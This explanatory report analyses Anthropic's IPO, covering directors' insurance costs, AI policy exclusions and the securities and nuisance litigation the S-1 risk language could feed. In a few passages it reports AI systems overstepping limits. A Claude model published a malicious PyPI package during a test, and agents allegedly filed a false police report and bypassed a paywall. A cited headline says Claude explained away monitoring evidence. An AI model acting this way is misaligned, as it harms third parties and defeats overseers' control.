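Even extremely large Delaware companies tend to buy separate Side A policies for this reason, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer's *D&O Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025). The broker counts many more very large derivative settlements in the past ten years than in the ten before. But it knows of only one case in which independent directors paid personally for breaching their duties to a company, over a merger in 1980. (WorldCom's directors paid to settle a securities suit.) A candidate for Anthropic's board would therefore face little risk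 of paying personally if the insurance was adequate.

Since 2022, Delaware has also allowed companies to provide this cover through a captive, an insurer that the company itself owns. Anthropic could easily afford to fund one, but directors might prefer an outside insurer, because creditors could try to claim the captive's money if Anthropic went bankrupt.

### Why a listing raises the price

Policies for private companies usually exclude claims over a public share sale, so a company needs new cover before its shares start trading. *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits* (Snape, 2026) reports a brokerage executive's advice that companies should review their insurance well before trading begins.

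The new policy covers claims from many more people. Those who buy shares in the offering can sue over a misleading prospectus, and later buyers can sue over misleading statements.

Potential losses also grow with the company's market value. If a $5 billion company's shares fall by 20%, its shareholders lose $1 billion. The same fall would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $260 billion, based on its value of about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) put the value briefly above $2 trillion that morning. The two reports probably counted different numbers of shares, since the difference is too large for the price change alone to explain.

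Most of the $260 billion could never become a successful claim. Many shareholders bought long before the disputed statement, and settlements usually recover a small part of investors' losses. But a settlement of 0.5% of that amount would cost $1.3 billion, more than four times the tower in the example. Each insurer would still lose no more than its own limit, but those near the top of the tower would be more likely to pay, so they would charge more.

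Investors usually sue after a sharp fall in the share price, which gives them losses to claim. Anthropic's shares fell by almost a quarter from their first-day close to their low the following week. A fall like that can lead to a securities suit and several derivative suits at once, all drawing on the same tower of insurance policies.

Insurers could also face accumulation without any AI model malfunctioning, because if AI shares fell together, many companies could make claims in the same month. The D&O Diary's *What to Watch in the World of D&O* (2026), a yearly review by a blog on directors' liability, warns that the AI boom could be a bubble like the internet-share bubble that burst in 2000. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that nine large technology companies have $3 trillion of AI debt that does not appear on their balance sheets.

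### Premiums and lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's costs rose while D&O insurance was fairly cheap. Woodruff Sawyer's price index for public companies, which starts at 1.0 in early 2018, peaked at 4.7 after three years of sharp increases and had fallen to 1.8 by the second quarter of 2025. New insurers had helped push prices down, and few companies were going public and needing cover. Newly listed companies used to pay much more than established ones, but the gap had closed by early 2024.

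Companies differ widely, which the average does not show. The table shows how premiums changed for the broker's clients when they renewed in the first half of 2025.

| Clients | Paid less | Paid more |
|---|---|---|
| All public companies | 70% | 26% |
| Technology companies | 56% | 41% |
| Companies worth over $10 billion | 46% | 54% |
| Companies public for five years or less | 81% | 16% |

Anthropic belongs in all four rows, but its size probably matters most. Very few of the companies worth over $10 billion are worth close to $1 trillion.

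In the same report, a third of the insurers surveyed expected premiums for established public companies to rise in 2026, up from 12% a year earlier. By September 2026, The D&O Diary found that prices had stopped falling in many cases, but a general rise still looked unlikely because insurers had plenty of capacity and were mostly profitable. New listings also remained scarce. *Anthropic Stands Alone as Rest of IPO Market Slows to a Crawl* (Hughes and Lipschultz, 2026) described Anthropic's offering as one of the few large ones still going ahead in October. Anthropic's move to the public market and its enormous value are therefore much better explanations for its higher costs than a general rise in prices.

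The number of lawsuits has also been fairly stable. Investors filed 100 securities class actions in the first half of 2025, against 104 a year earlier, and Woodruff Sawyer expected about 200 for the full year, close to the ten-year average of 204. Settlements totaled $1.1 billion in that half-year, with a median of $16 million, compared with a record $4.1 billion in all of 2024. Companies that had been public for three years or less faced 20% of the suits in 2024, down from 32% in 2020, but the broker attributes the decline to the shortage of new listings.

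AI is a growing cause of these suits. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities litigation, counted 15 AI-related class actions in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Early cases mostly accused companies of exaggerating what their AI could do. The D&O Diary describes a wider range of claims in 2026. Investors sued Intuit and ZoomInfo for allegedly hiding the threat that AI posed to their businesses, and sued Microsoft, Wix and Rackspace over their disclosures about AI spending.

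Shareholders have also filed derivative suits against the leaders of Adobe, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, alleging that they knowingly used copyrighted material to develop AI. D&O policies would not normally pay the copyright claims, but they may cover a suit accusing directors of breaching their duties by allowing the copying. The D&O Diary calls this an example of "silent AI", meaning AI-related risk that a policy covers only because its wording neither includes nor excludes it. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for a similar suit because it settled copyright claims for $1.5 billion.

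### A board that balances profit and safety

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic said it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

This duty gives directors a good defense when they put safety ahead of profit. According to EconoTimes, the company warned that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if testing raises concerns, and that this could hurt its competitive position. If it withheld a model, lost $10 billion in sales and its shares fell, Delaware law would protect the directors' decision as long as they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act irrationally. Directors of ordinary companies get similar protection for business decisions, but they have to justify sacrificing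 profit as good for shareholders in the long run.

The balancing duty could also increase claims. Sharma (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. If the board ended a pause to meet a target and a serious incident followed, shareholders could argue that the board had ignored the company's purpose. They could also bring a securities suit if Anthropic had misled them about how it decides when to pause. People harmed by the model could not enforce the duty, because Delaware gives that right only to shareholders.

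Those shareholders need a fairly small stake to sue over the balance. At a listed company, they must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic that means $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its June IPO according to CBS News, made such suits far harder to bring. The D&O Diary reports that it moved from Delaware to Texas and adopted a rule requiring shareholders to own 3% of the company to file a derivative suit. At Anthropic's first-day value, 3% would be worth $39 billion.

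SpaceX also requires arbitration and bars class actions for many shareholder disputes. These terms might not stop suits under federal securities law, but if courts upheld them, SpaceX's insurers would face less risk than Anthropic's. A 2025 change in Delaware law appears to prevent companies incorporated there from sending all such disputes to arbitration.

Directors of any Delaware corporation can face a claim that they failed to oversee safety, so such a claim would not depend on the balancing duty. Abrams, who writes for The D&O Diary, notes that directors can be liable if they "utterly fail" to set up a system for reporting problems to the board. They can also be liable if they knowingly ignore serious warnings. Abrams suggests that companies using Claude could face such suits over copyright, but the break-ins during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests would be a more direct basis for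 a suit. Anthropic could answer that it investigated and disclosed them. Shareholders rarely win these cases, but the Boeing settlement shows that they can be expensive when safety is central to the business.

Outside critics can make it harder for directors to claim they weren't warned. Insurance Journal's *NYC Comptroller Levine Urges Anthropic to Pause US IPO* (2026) reported that New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wanted Anthropic to delay its listing until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. But public warnings also help the company defend itself against investors who say they did not know about the risks.

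### Who controls the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. A limited liability company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

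The trust could reduce claims that directors were serving the founders' interests, because the founders do not normally choose most of the board. It would help less if shareholders thought the founders and employees could use their power over the trust to get the decisions they wanted.

The founders' votes make a hostile takeover almost impossible, which removes one common source of lawsuits. But Delaware courts look more closely at deals between a company and the people who control it. If Anthropic bought a business from one of its founders, for example, shareholders could argue that it had paid too much. A 2025 law made it easier for companies to protect such deals from challenge.

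Shareholders who dislike the company's direction also have few options besides suing or selling their shares. Anthropic warns in the filing that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. At most companies, shareholders could try to vote out the board.

These arrangements mainly affect derivative suits. An investor who alleges that the prospectus was misleading has the same claim regardless of who elected the directors, and such claims are the main reason insurance costs more after a listing. An insurer would therefore have good reason to pay more attention to Anthropic's market value and the accuracy of its public statements than to the trust.

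### A warning most new companies give

Anthropic's disclosure about the cost of D&O insurance reveals very little about Anthropic. Companies going public have warned for years that this insurance will cost more and that they might have to accept less coverage. A software company with no unusual safety risks would probably write the same thing.

The premium is also unlikely to matter much to Anthropic's finances. If the $300 million tower in the example cost an average of $50,000 for each $1 million of cover, the company would pay $15 million a year, less than 0.1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A premium ten times as large would still be less than 1% of that quarter's revenue.

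Investors would learn more from the policy's limits, the amount reserved for Side A and any exclusions for AI. An insurer's refusal to cover suits over safety failures would be a much clearer warning than a higher premium. SEC rules require an S-1 to describe in general terms how a company insures and indemnifies its directors, but not to give the premium or the limits. Companies also have a reason to keep the limits private, because investors' lawyers often treat the available insurance as a settlement target.

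## How insurers read the filing

Liberty's cyber chief called Anthropic's warning about catastrophic losses "a signal", according to *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* (Sellers, 2026), published two days after the filing. The remark commits Liberty to very little, because an insurer can take the warning seriously without agreeing that the whole industry would be unable to pay.

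Journalists covering insurance often put the warning more strongly than Anthropic had. Sellers left out the word "potentially" and wrote that the company had described its potential risks as bigger than the insurance industry. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, reminded insurance professionals that their clients were using Claude and predicted that the phrase about existential risks would come up in litigation. On 29 October, Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* presented the filing as a message to insurers as well as investors.

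The reminder about clients matters more to most insurers than the phrase about humanity. Few of them insure Anthropic, but almost every business insurer has customers who use AI. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for losses it never considered when it set the price.

### One failed agent, four policies

In September 2025 Erin Kenneally, writing for a cyber insurance news site, asked whether a company's policy would pay if customers sued over damage done by its AI agents. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) took up the same question after one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests went wrong. In the test, Claude Mythos 5 opened a disposable email account and published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 were isolated test machines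 run by security companies, so the damage was probably slight.

A similar mistake could cost much more. Suppose a listed software company uses a Claude agent to maintain a program that runs its customers' warehouses. The agent publishes a faulty update, without any attack on the company. The update deletes customers' records and switches off the refrigeration in one warehouse, where food spoils and a worker gets hurt. The software company's share price falls and investors sue.

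| Loss | Amount | Policy most likely to pay | A reason the insurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's repairs and lost income | $3 million | Cyber | Nobody broke into the system |
| Customers' lost records and business | $10 million | Professional liability | The agent was not an employee or contractor |
| Spoiled food and the worker's injury | $4 million | General liability | The policy has an AI exclusion |
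| The investors' lawsuit | $8 million | Directors' and officers' | The policy has an AI exclusion |

Cyber insurance mainly covers security breaches. The software company had given the agent permission to publish updates, so the insurer could argue there was no unauthorized access. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, but often with a lower limit.

Insurers have fewer doubts about attacks in which criminals use AI. The broker Willis Towers Watson said cyber policies generally respond to attacks regardless of the attackers' tools, in guidance published by Airmic, an association of risk managers. The head of the cyber practice at the insurer HSB made a similar case for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber insurance (Snape, 2026, *You can’t really separate them*). Neither position settles whether cyber policies cover losses that AI causes without an attacker.

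Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, covers claims from customers who lose money because of mistakes in a company's work. It fits the lost records best. The insurer might say that its policy covers only the work of employees and contractors. The software company could answer that its employees made the mistakes, because they chose the agent, gave it access and failed to check the update.

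General liability insurance covers injuries and damage to physical property. The standard American policy does not count electronic data as physical property, so it would not pay for the deleted records. Spoiled food and an injured worker are ordinary claims, and the policy might cover both without mentioning AI, unless the insurer had added an exclusion.

The directors' and officers' policy would normally cover the investors' lawsuit. An AI model can cause this kind of claim without malfunctioning. Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, gives the example of an officer who consults a model before making a decision that investors later dislike.

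If all four policies paid, the insurers would owe $25 million, less any retentions. If AI exclusions removed the last two claims, they would owe $13 million. If the cyber insurer also won its argument about unauthorized access, they would owe $10 million, and the software company would have to pay the other $15 million itself.

One insurer might have sold the company all four policies through different departments. If each policy had a $10 million limit, each department would see a possible loss of $10 million, while the insurer could lose $40 million on one customer. Losses from thousands of other customers would add to that. To know its exposure to Claude, an insurer would need to add up policies from departments that may not ask customers which AI models they use.

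The insurers could try to recover their money from Anthropic. An insurer that pays a loss can usually take over the customer's right to claim against whoever caused it, which is called subrogation. But the insurer gets only the rights the customer had, and Anthropic's standard contract caps most claims at a year's fees. If the software company had paid $500,000 in fees for the year, its insurers could recover at most that much through its contract claim, or 2% of the $25 million.

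Anthropic's liability caps leave its customers' insurers with losses they might otherwise have recovered from the company. These caps are a better reason for insurers to study the S-1 than its warning about a catastrophe, because they also apply to losses from ordinary accidents.

### What insurers learned from cyberattacks

Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks and called it silent cyber. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies whose coverage of such an attack was unclear. Its insurers refused to pay, citing exclusions for acts of war because Western governments blamed the Russian military. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

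In 2020, Lloyd's began requiring its members to state whether their policies covered cyber losses, starting with property insurance. Insurers could then exclude these losses from ordinary policies and sell cyber insurance separately.

Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* warns that this approach may not work twice. The article focuses on liability insurance, where AI risk is building up unnoticed. Insurers would struggle to separate AI from the rest of a customer's business because employees may use it for a small part of almost any task, whereas a cyberattack usually involves an identifiable break-in or outage.

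Lawyers already use AI research tools. Suppose a lawyer asks one to summarize a contract, misses an error in the summary and gives a client bad advice. The client has an ordinary malpractice claim, and the lawyer might have made the same mistake without AI. If the firm's insurer excluded every claim connected with AI, the firm could lose coverage for a large and growing share of its normal work.

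George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurance startup Testudo, told S&P Global that AI would probably affect every type of insurance. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, says in *AI Catastrophe Risk* that cyber and crime policies generally still cover familiar attacks made worse by AI. But it considers much of AI risk new, and proposes a separate framework that extends well beyond cyber insurance.

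AI agents make the uncertainty more urgent. *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, September 2026) cited an industry report that found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies never designed for autonomous systems. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that insurers were divided, with no clear standard, and that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over cyber, professional liability and third-party claims.

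American courts usually interpret ambiguous wording in an insurance policy in the customer's favor, because the insurer wrote the policy. A company whose policy is silent on a risk may therefore have a good claim, though it might have to sue to get paid.

### AI exclusions

Insurers began rewriting their policies well before Anthropic's filing. The law firm Fenwick says they are removing ambiguity about AI coverage by expressly including AI or, more commonly, excluding it.

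The most widely available exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of Verisk that writes standard policy forms for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance:

- The first removes injuries, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims.
- The second removes only personal and advertising injury.
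- The third applies to separate policies for harm caused by a company's products or completed work.

All three concern harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Claude clearly fits that definition, though an older machine learning system that only sorts parcels might not.

Many courts read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only a loose connection. In the warehouse example, the insurer could refuse to pay for the spoiled food and the injury even though faulty refrigeration was the immediate cause. The software company might argue that its employees' failure to test the update was a separate cause. The outcome would depend on state law and the rest of the policy.

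W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability insurance. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. The insurer could use it to deny claims from a company accused of using AI badly, and perhaps from one accused of exaggerating what its AI could do. A policy with this exclusion would be of little use to Anthropic because its whole business is developing AI.

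In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans then to use its exclusions. An insurer may file wording years before needing it, so a filing shows that the insurer is worried but not how many customers have lost coverage.

The case for exclusions is that an insurer shouldn't promise to pay for a risk it cannot estimate. If it covers AI losses at no extra charge and they turn out to be large, its other customers may have to pay higher premiums. With a clear exclusion, a company also knows that it needs to buy protection elsewhere.

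Suitable insurance may not be available. Cyber policies often exclude physical injuries on the assumption that general liability insurance will pay for them. If the general liability insurer then excludes AI, neither policy covers the warehouse worker's injury. CSIS argues that insurers' retreat from AI could slow its adoption, and has proposed four government measures to develop the market. Marsh's chief executive warned about exclusions in October 2026. As the largest insurance broker, Marsh has a commercial interest in persuading insurers to offer more cover, but it also hears early from customers who can't find any.

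Competition limits insurers' ability to impose AI exclusions. Because capital is plentiful, a company that dislikes one can look for an insurer that doesn't insist on it. Exclusions would spread much faster if reinsurers refused to cover AI losses.

### Policies that cover AI

Some insurers state that they cover AI. Liberty Mutual sells cyber policies that expressly include generative AI. In 2024 AXA XL launched cyber cover for businesses that develop their own generative AI models, as S&P Global reported. The cover includes risks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material used to train a model. The same year, the cyber insurer Coalition added wording confirming that its policies cover security failures caused by AI and fraudulent payments obtained with deepfakes.

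These additions mostly clarify or extend cyber insurance. They may not help the software company in the example, whose largest loss is a claim from customers over a mistake.

Specialist AI policies come closer. In 2025 the startup Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, introduced one that can pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla's example was a chatbot that at first gave correct information 95% of the time and later only 85%. A chatbot that had been right 85% of the time from the start would not qualify. Because the policy covers a decline in performance, the insurer can test the system before selling the policy and compare later results with that test. A customer whose agent makes one disastrous decision after a year of good work might have trouble showing that average performance had fallen.

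Testudo, which also has backing from Lloyd's, combines insurance with help finding and reducing a company's AI risks. Both startups may learn things a general insurer does not know, such as which model a customer uses and who checks its output.

The highest limits CSIS found from specialist insurers, $25 million to $50 million, would be enough for the warehouse accident. Matching Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement would take 30 policies of $50 million each. Specialist insurance can therefore help many businesses that use Claude, but it would add little to what Anthropic could collect after a catastrophe.

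Dedicated AI policies may also attract mostly high-risk customers, because a company that expects losses from AI has more reason to buy one than a company that uses AI to edit emails. Claims would then rise, insurers would raise premiums, and safer customers would leave. Including AI in ordinary policies avoids this by spreading the cost over all policyholders, but it makes the risk hard to price again.

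### The Australian warnings

Regulators had warned Australian insurers about AI before Anthropic filed its S-1. Lucas notes that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises insurers, banks and pension funds, warned company boards in April 2026. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, issued its own warning in May.

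A court penalized FIIG Securities, a financial firm, for failing to protect its clients from cyber threats for more than four years. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) says ASIC used the case to stress that firms must give their cyber defenses enough money and staff, and must be able to show that those defenses work.

Anthropic warned that insurers might not have enough capacity for a catastrophe, while ASIC was telling firms to protect their own systems. An insurer can face both problems if it uses Claude to process claims and also insures customers who depend on Claude. A failure could then bring in thousands of claims just as its staff lost the tool they use to handle them.

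Australian companies also have reason to plan for losing access to a working model, as the US government's temporary restrictions on foreign users in June 2026 showed.

Wider access to powerful models has also given more Australian organizations a stake in how those models behave. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to about 50 American technology companies. According to Insurance Business' *When the future arrives early*, it later extended access to about 150 organizations in 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure in Australia and New Zealand. These organizations can use the model to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do, which should reduce some insurance claims.

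Anthropic's prospectus included a public offer in Australia, which gave insurers another exposure there. Australian law lets investors claim compensation for losses caused by a misleading prospectus. If the shares fell sharply, Anthropic could face class actions in both Australia and the United States, and both might draw on the same directors' and officers' insurance. The Australian case would depend on what Anthropic had told investors, so the regulators' warnings would have little bearing on it.

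### A signal or a precaution

Direct Message News explains the existential-risk warning more simply: securities law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong. The same requirement explains the insurance warning, which Anthropic could include without showing that insurers lacked the money.

Anthropic is not an expert on the insurance industry's capacity, and its only advantage is that it knows how much cover its own brokers asked for, how much insurers offered and at what price. If 40 insurers had refused to increase their limits, that would be strong evidence of a shortage. The passages quoted in the press contain no such information.

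The precautionary reading is therefore right about capacity. The warning should hardly change anyone's estimate of how much all insurers together could pay, because their capital and the limits they offer are much better evidence.

It is still reasonable to call the filing a signal, because it gives insurers that had never asked their customers about AI agents a good reason to start. Anthropic, which sells AI to thousands of businesses, has told the public that its insurance might be inadequate and that its models have broken into outside systems. Insurers could ask which systems a customer's agent can change, whether a person approves those changes, and how much the customer could recover from the developer. The answers would help them price coverage whether or not a catastrophe ever happens.

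The insurers that cover Anthropic probably learned less from the filing, because they can question the company's executives before offering a policy and may have seen details that the prospectus leaves out.

### Whether insurers changed their terms

No insurer is publicly known to have changed its terms, prices or limits because of the filing. The filing can't have caused the rising cost of Anthropic's directors' and officers' insurance, because it disclosed that increase.

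Insurers had already been reconsidering their policies for months, largely because of Mythos. Finance ministers, central bankers and regulators discussed the model at International Monetary Fund meetings in April, according to *Claude Mythos, silent AI and the insurance industry’s next inflection point* (Healy, McCoy and Hopkins, 2026). That month Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer Chubb, said that "policy conditions and pricing are on our minds" (Loney, 2026, *Chubb’s Greenberg*).

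Other insurance executives were less concerned. In June, Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer and reinsurer Everest, said the industry was in "the same arms race we were before AI" and criticized the media for exaggerating the danger from Mythos (Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026)). Williamson was talking about attackers and defenders using similar tools. His argument is much less reassuring about an agent that causes damage by mistake, because better defenses against criminals would not necessarily stop it.

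Willis Towers Watson found no evidence that Mythos had immediately changed cyber prices or policies. In April, Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* suggested that wording might change before prices did, and reported the view that market conditions would probably persist unless large losses appeared. A warning in a prospectus is not such a loss, and if Mythos did not move the market even after alarming finance ministers, a paragraph about insurance was unlikely to do so within six weeks.

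Changes could also take time to appear. Most business policies last a year, and an insurer usually can't add an exclusion halfway through. Many reinsurance contracts renew on 1 January, so the January 2027 renewals are the first that could fully reflect the filing. Even if many insurers added AI exclusions then, it would be hard to attribute them to Anthropic's warning, because ISO's forms would already have been available for a year and insurers would also have the summer's break-ins to consider.

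## How the risk language could be used in court

On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its S-1, Lucas wrote in Insurance Business that the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" was now in a legal document and "will be cited in litigation". Seventeen days later, four nonprofits quoted the filing in a lawsuit, though they cited its warning about insurers' capacity as evidence of the scale of the danger.

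Plaintiffs will probably quote the risk language, since they can quote almost anything in a complaint. Whether it would help them win is harder to predict and depends on who is suing, because an investor has to prove very different things from someone injured by an AI-assisted attack.

### The suit to stop frontier development

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

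In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits base much of their argument on statements by the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". They also quote page 53 of Anthropic's second amendment to the S-1, filed two days before the suit, on "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident", and add that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the risk. The claim about insurers is a reasonable paraphrase of the filing, though it omits Anthropic's word "potentially".

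California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and plaintiffs can show that a practice is unlawful by showing that it violates another law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits list five such practices, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking to Halt Frontier AI Development*, adds that the nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or enjoyment.

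Anthropic's warnings could support the nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The S-1 is good evidence that Anthropic knows its technology is dangerous. But the paint had already contaminated the homes, whereas the insurance warning concerns an event that may never happen.

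The nonprofits also face obstacles that quoting the risk language would not remove. They must show that they lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting resources to fight the practice it challenges. Judges can also decline to hear a case under this law if it would require them to set complex economic policy, and having to decide whether five of the country's leading AI developers may build new models would give a judge good reason to do so.

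The incidents in the complaint are stronger evidence than the warnings because they let the plaintiffs argue about harm that has occurred and what the company could have done to prevent it. The nonprofits write that AI agents submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The news reports they cite attribute both incidents to Anthropic's models.

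No court had ruled on the suit by 13 November, and none of the companies had filed a response. A Florida judge may rule on a similar question sooner. Jones reports that the state's attorney general asked in September for an order stopping OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending.

### When a warning protects the company

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought in the share sale can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually don't have to show that they read the prospectus.

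Investors can sue Anthropic, its directors, the executives who signed the registration statement, and the underwriters (the banks that managed the sale). The S-1's cover listed 22 underwriters in early November, according to Rijo. Directors and underwriters, but not Anthropic, can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully and reasonably believed the statements.

Warnings still protect the company in most cases. If an AI disaster destroyed half of Anthropic's value, investors could hardly argue that the company had hidden the possibility. Judges may also dismiss a claim over an optimistic forecast if the forecast came with specific warnings. This rule, called "bespeaks caution", is especially useful in an initial public offering, because the statutory protection Congress created for forecasts in 1995 does not cover such offerings.

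In a suit by investors, the existential-risk phrase would mostly help Anthropic. An investor would have to show that the company got something important wrong or left it out, and a general statement about danger to humanity does not identify such an error or omission.

### When the risk has already happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. Alphabet learned in March 2018 that a software flaw had exposed private data from its Google+ social network. Its risk factors warned that such problems could occur, and in its next two quarterly reports the company said those risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed investors to sue over the reports. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

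The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to Facebook in 2023. The company had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, and investors alleged that it already knew the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands.

In both rulings, the court decided only that the investors had alleged enough to continue, not that the company had broken the law. Both cases also arose under a law that requires proof that the company misled investors intentionally or recklessly. Section 11 does not require that proof, so the same argument would be more dangerous for a company that has just sold shares.

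Other courts have been less receptive. In a 2015 case against Yum! Brands, which owns KFC, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors concern the future and that a reasonable investor would not read them as a report on the present. But Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so investors who sued there in federal court could rely on the Ninth Circuit's more favorable rulings.

Anthropic's lawyers appear to have written the S-1 with this problem in mind. ABC News quotes the company's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Because Anthropic discloses that circumvention has already happened, it is hard to accuse the company of treating it as hypothetical. The table applies the test to four passages.

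| What Anthropic wrote | What it knew | Would investors have a good claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards "have been" circumvented and may be again | People had got around them | No, because the company reported it |
| Insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" | Insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement | Probably not, because the S-1 also disclosed the shortfall |
| AI systems "could" take harmful actions independently | Its models had broken into outside systems during tests | Probably not, because the S-1 also disclosed the break-ins |
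| It "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy | Its internal estimates pointed that way | Only if it had already met the threshold |

Courts read a prospectus as a whole, so a company can use "could" in one paragraph if it discloses the relevant facts clearly in another. An undisclosed incident would be a much bigger problem. For example, if insurers had already refused to renew half of Anthropic's coverage, a warning that its policies "may not" be sufficient would leave out the most important fact. Nothing in the press coverage suggests this happened.

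Anthropic added the passage in the last row on 2 November, according to Rijo. It says the company "may imminently" cross a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework for matching its safeguards to the abilities of its models. The threshold is the point at which AI "dramatically" accelerates progress. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect on 18 November. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, investors could argue that "may imminently" was out of date.

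Investors' lawyers would want to see the internal estimates, especially because, by late November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model. But a change in those estimates after 18 November would not make the registration statement misleading. Anthropic amended the statement as late as 17 November (*S-1/A-3*, 2026).

### What a share is worth in damages

If a company sells shares at $100 and they are worth $60 when investors sue, an investor who bought in the offering and still holds the shares can recover at most $40 per share. Investors who paid more than the offer price can recover a smaller part of their loss.

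| What the investor did | Loss per share | Most the investor can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $100 and still holds | $40 | $40 |
| Paid $130 on the market and still holds | $70 | $40 |
| Paid $90 on the market and still holds | $30 | $30 |
| Paid $100 and sold at $75 before the suit | $25 | $25 |
| Paid $100 and sold at $80 after the suit began | $20 | $20 |
| Paid $100 and sold at $50 after the suit began | $50 | $40 |

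Section 11 damages are calculated from a purchase price no higher than the offer price, which was $83 for Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened and sold at the following week's low of $73.85 lost $37.65 a share but could claim no more than $9.15 of it under Section 11. To recover the rest, that investor would have to sue under the law that requires proof of intent or recklessness.

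On the morning of 4 December, Anthropic's shares traded at $114.44. An investor who still held them could not have claimed damages under Section 11, however misleading the prospectus was. For most buyers, a suit becomes worthwhile only if the price falls well below $83.

If the share price fell to $50, the loss would be $33 a share. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering, so investors could claim at most about $37 billion. The company could reduce this amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If $25 of the $33 came from a general drop in AI shares, the maximum would be about $9 billion, which is still about 30 times the hypothetical $300 million directors' and officers' tower described earlier.

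Fewer investors may be able to sue under Section 11 as time passes. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors must show they bought shares issued under the registration statement they are challenging. Investors who bought directly in the offering can show this easily, but it becomes difficult for later buyers once employees and early investors sell other shares on the same market, because buyers can't usually tell the shares apart. The companies that bought $26 billion of shares privately cannot use Section 11 for those shares.

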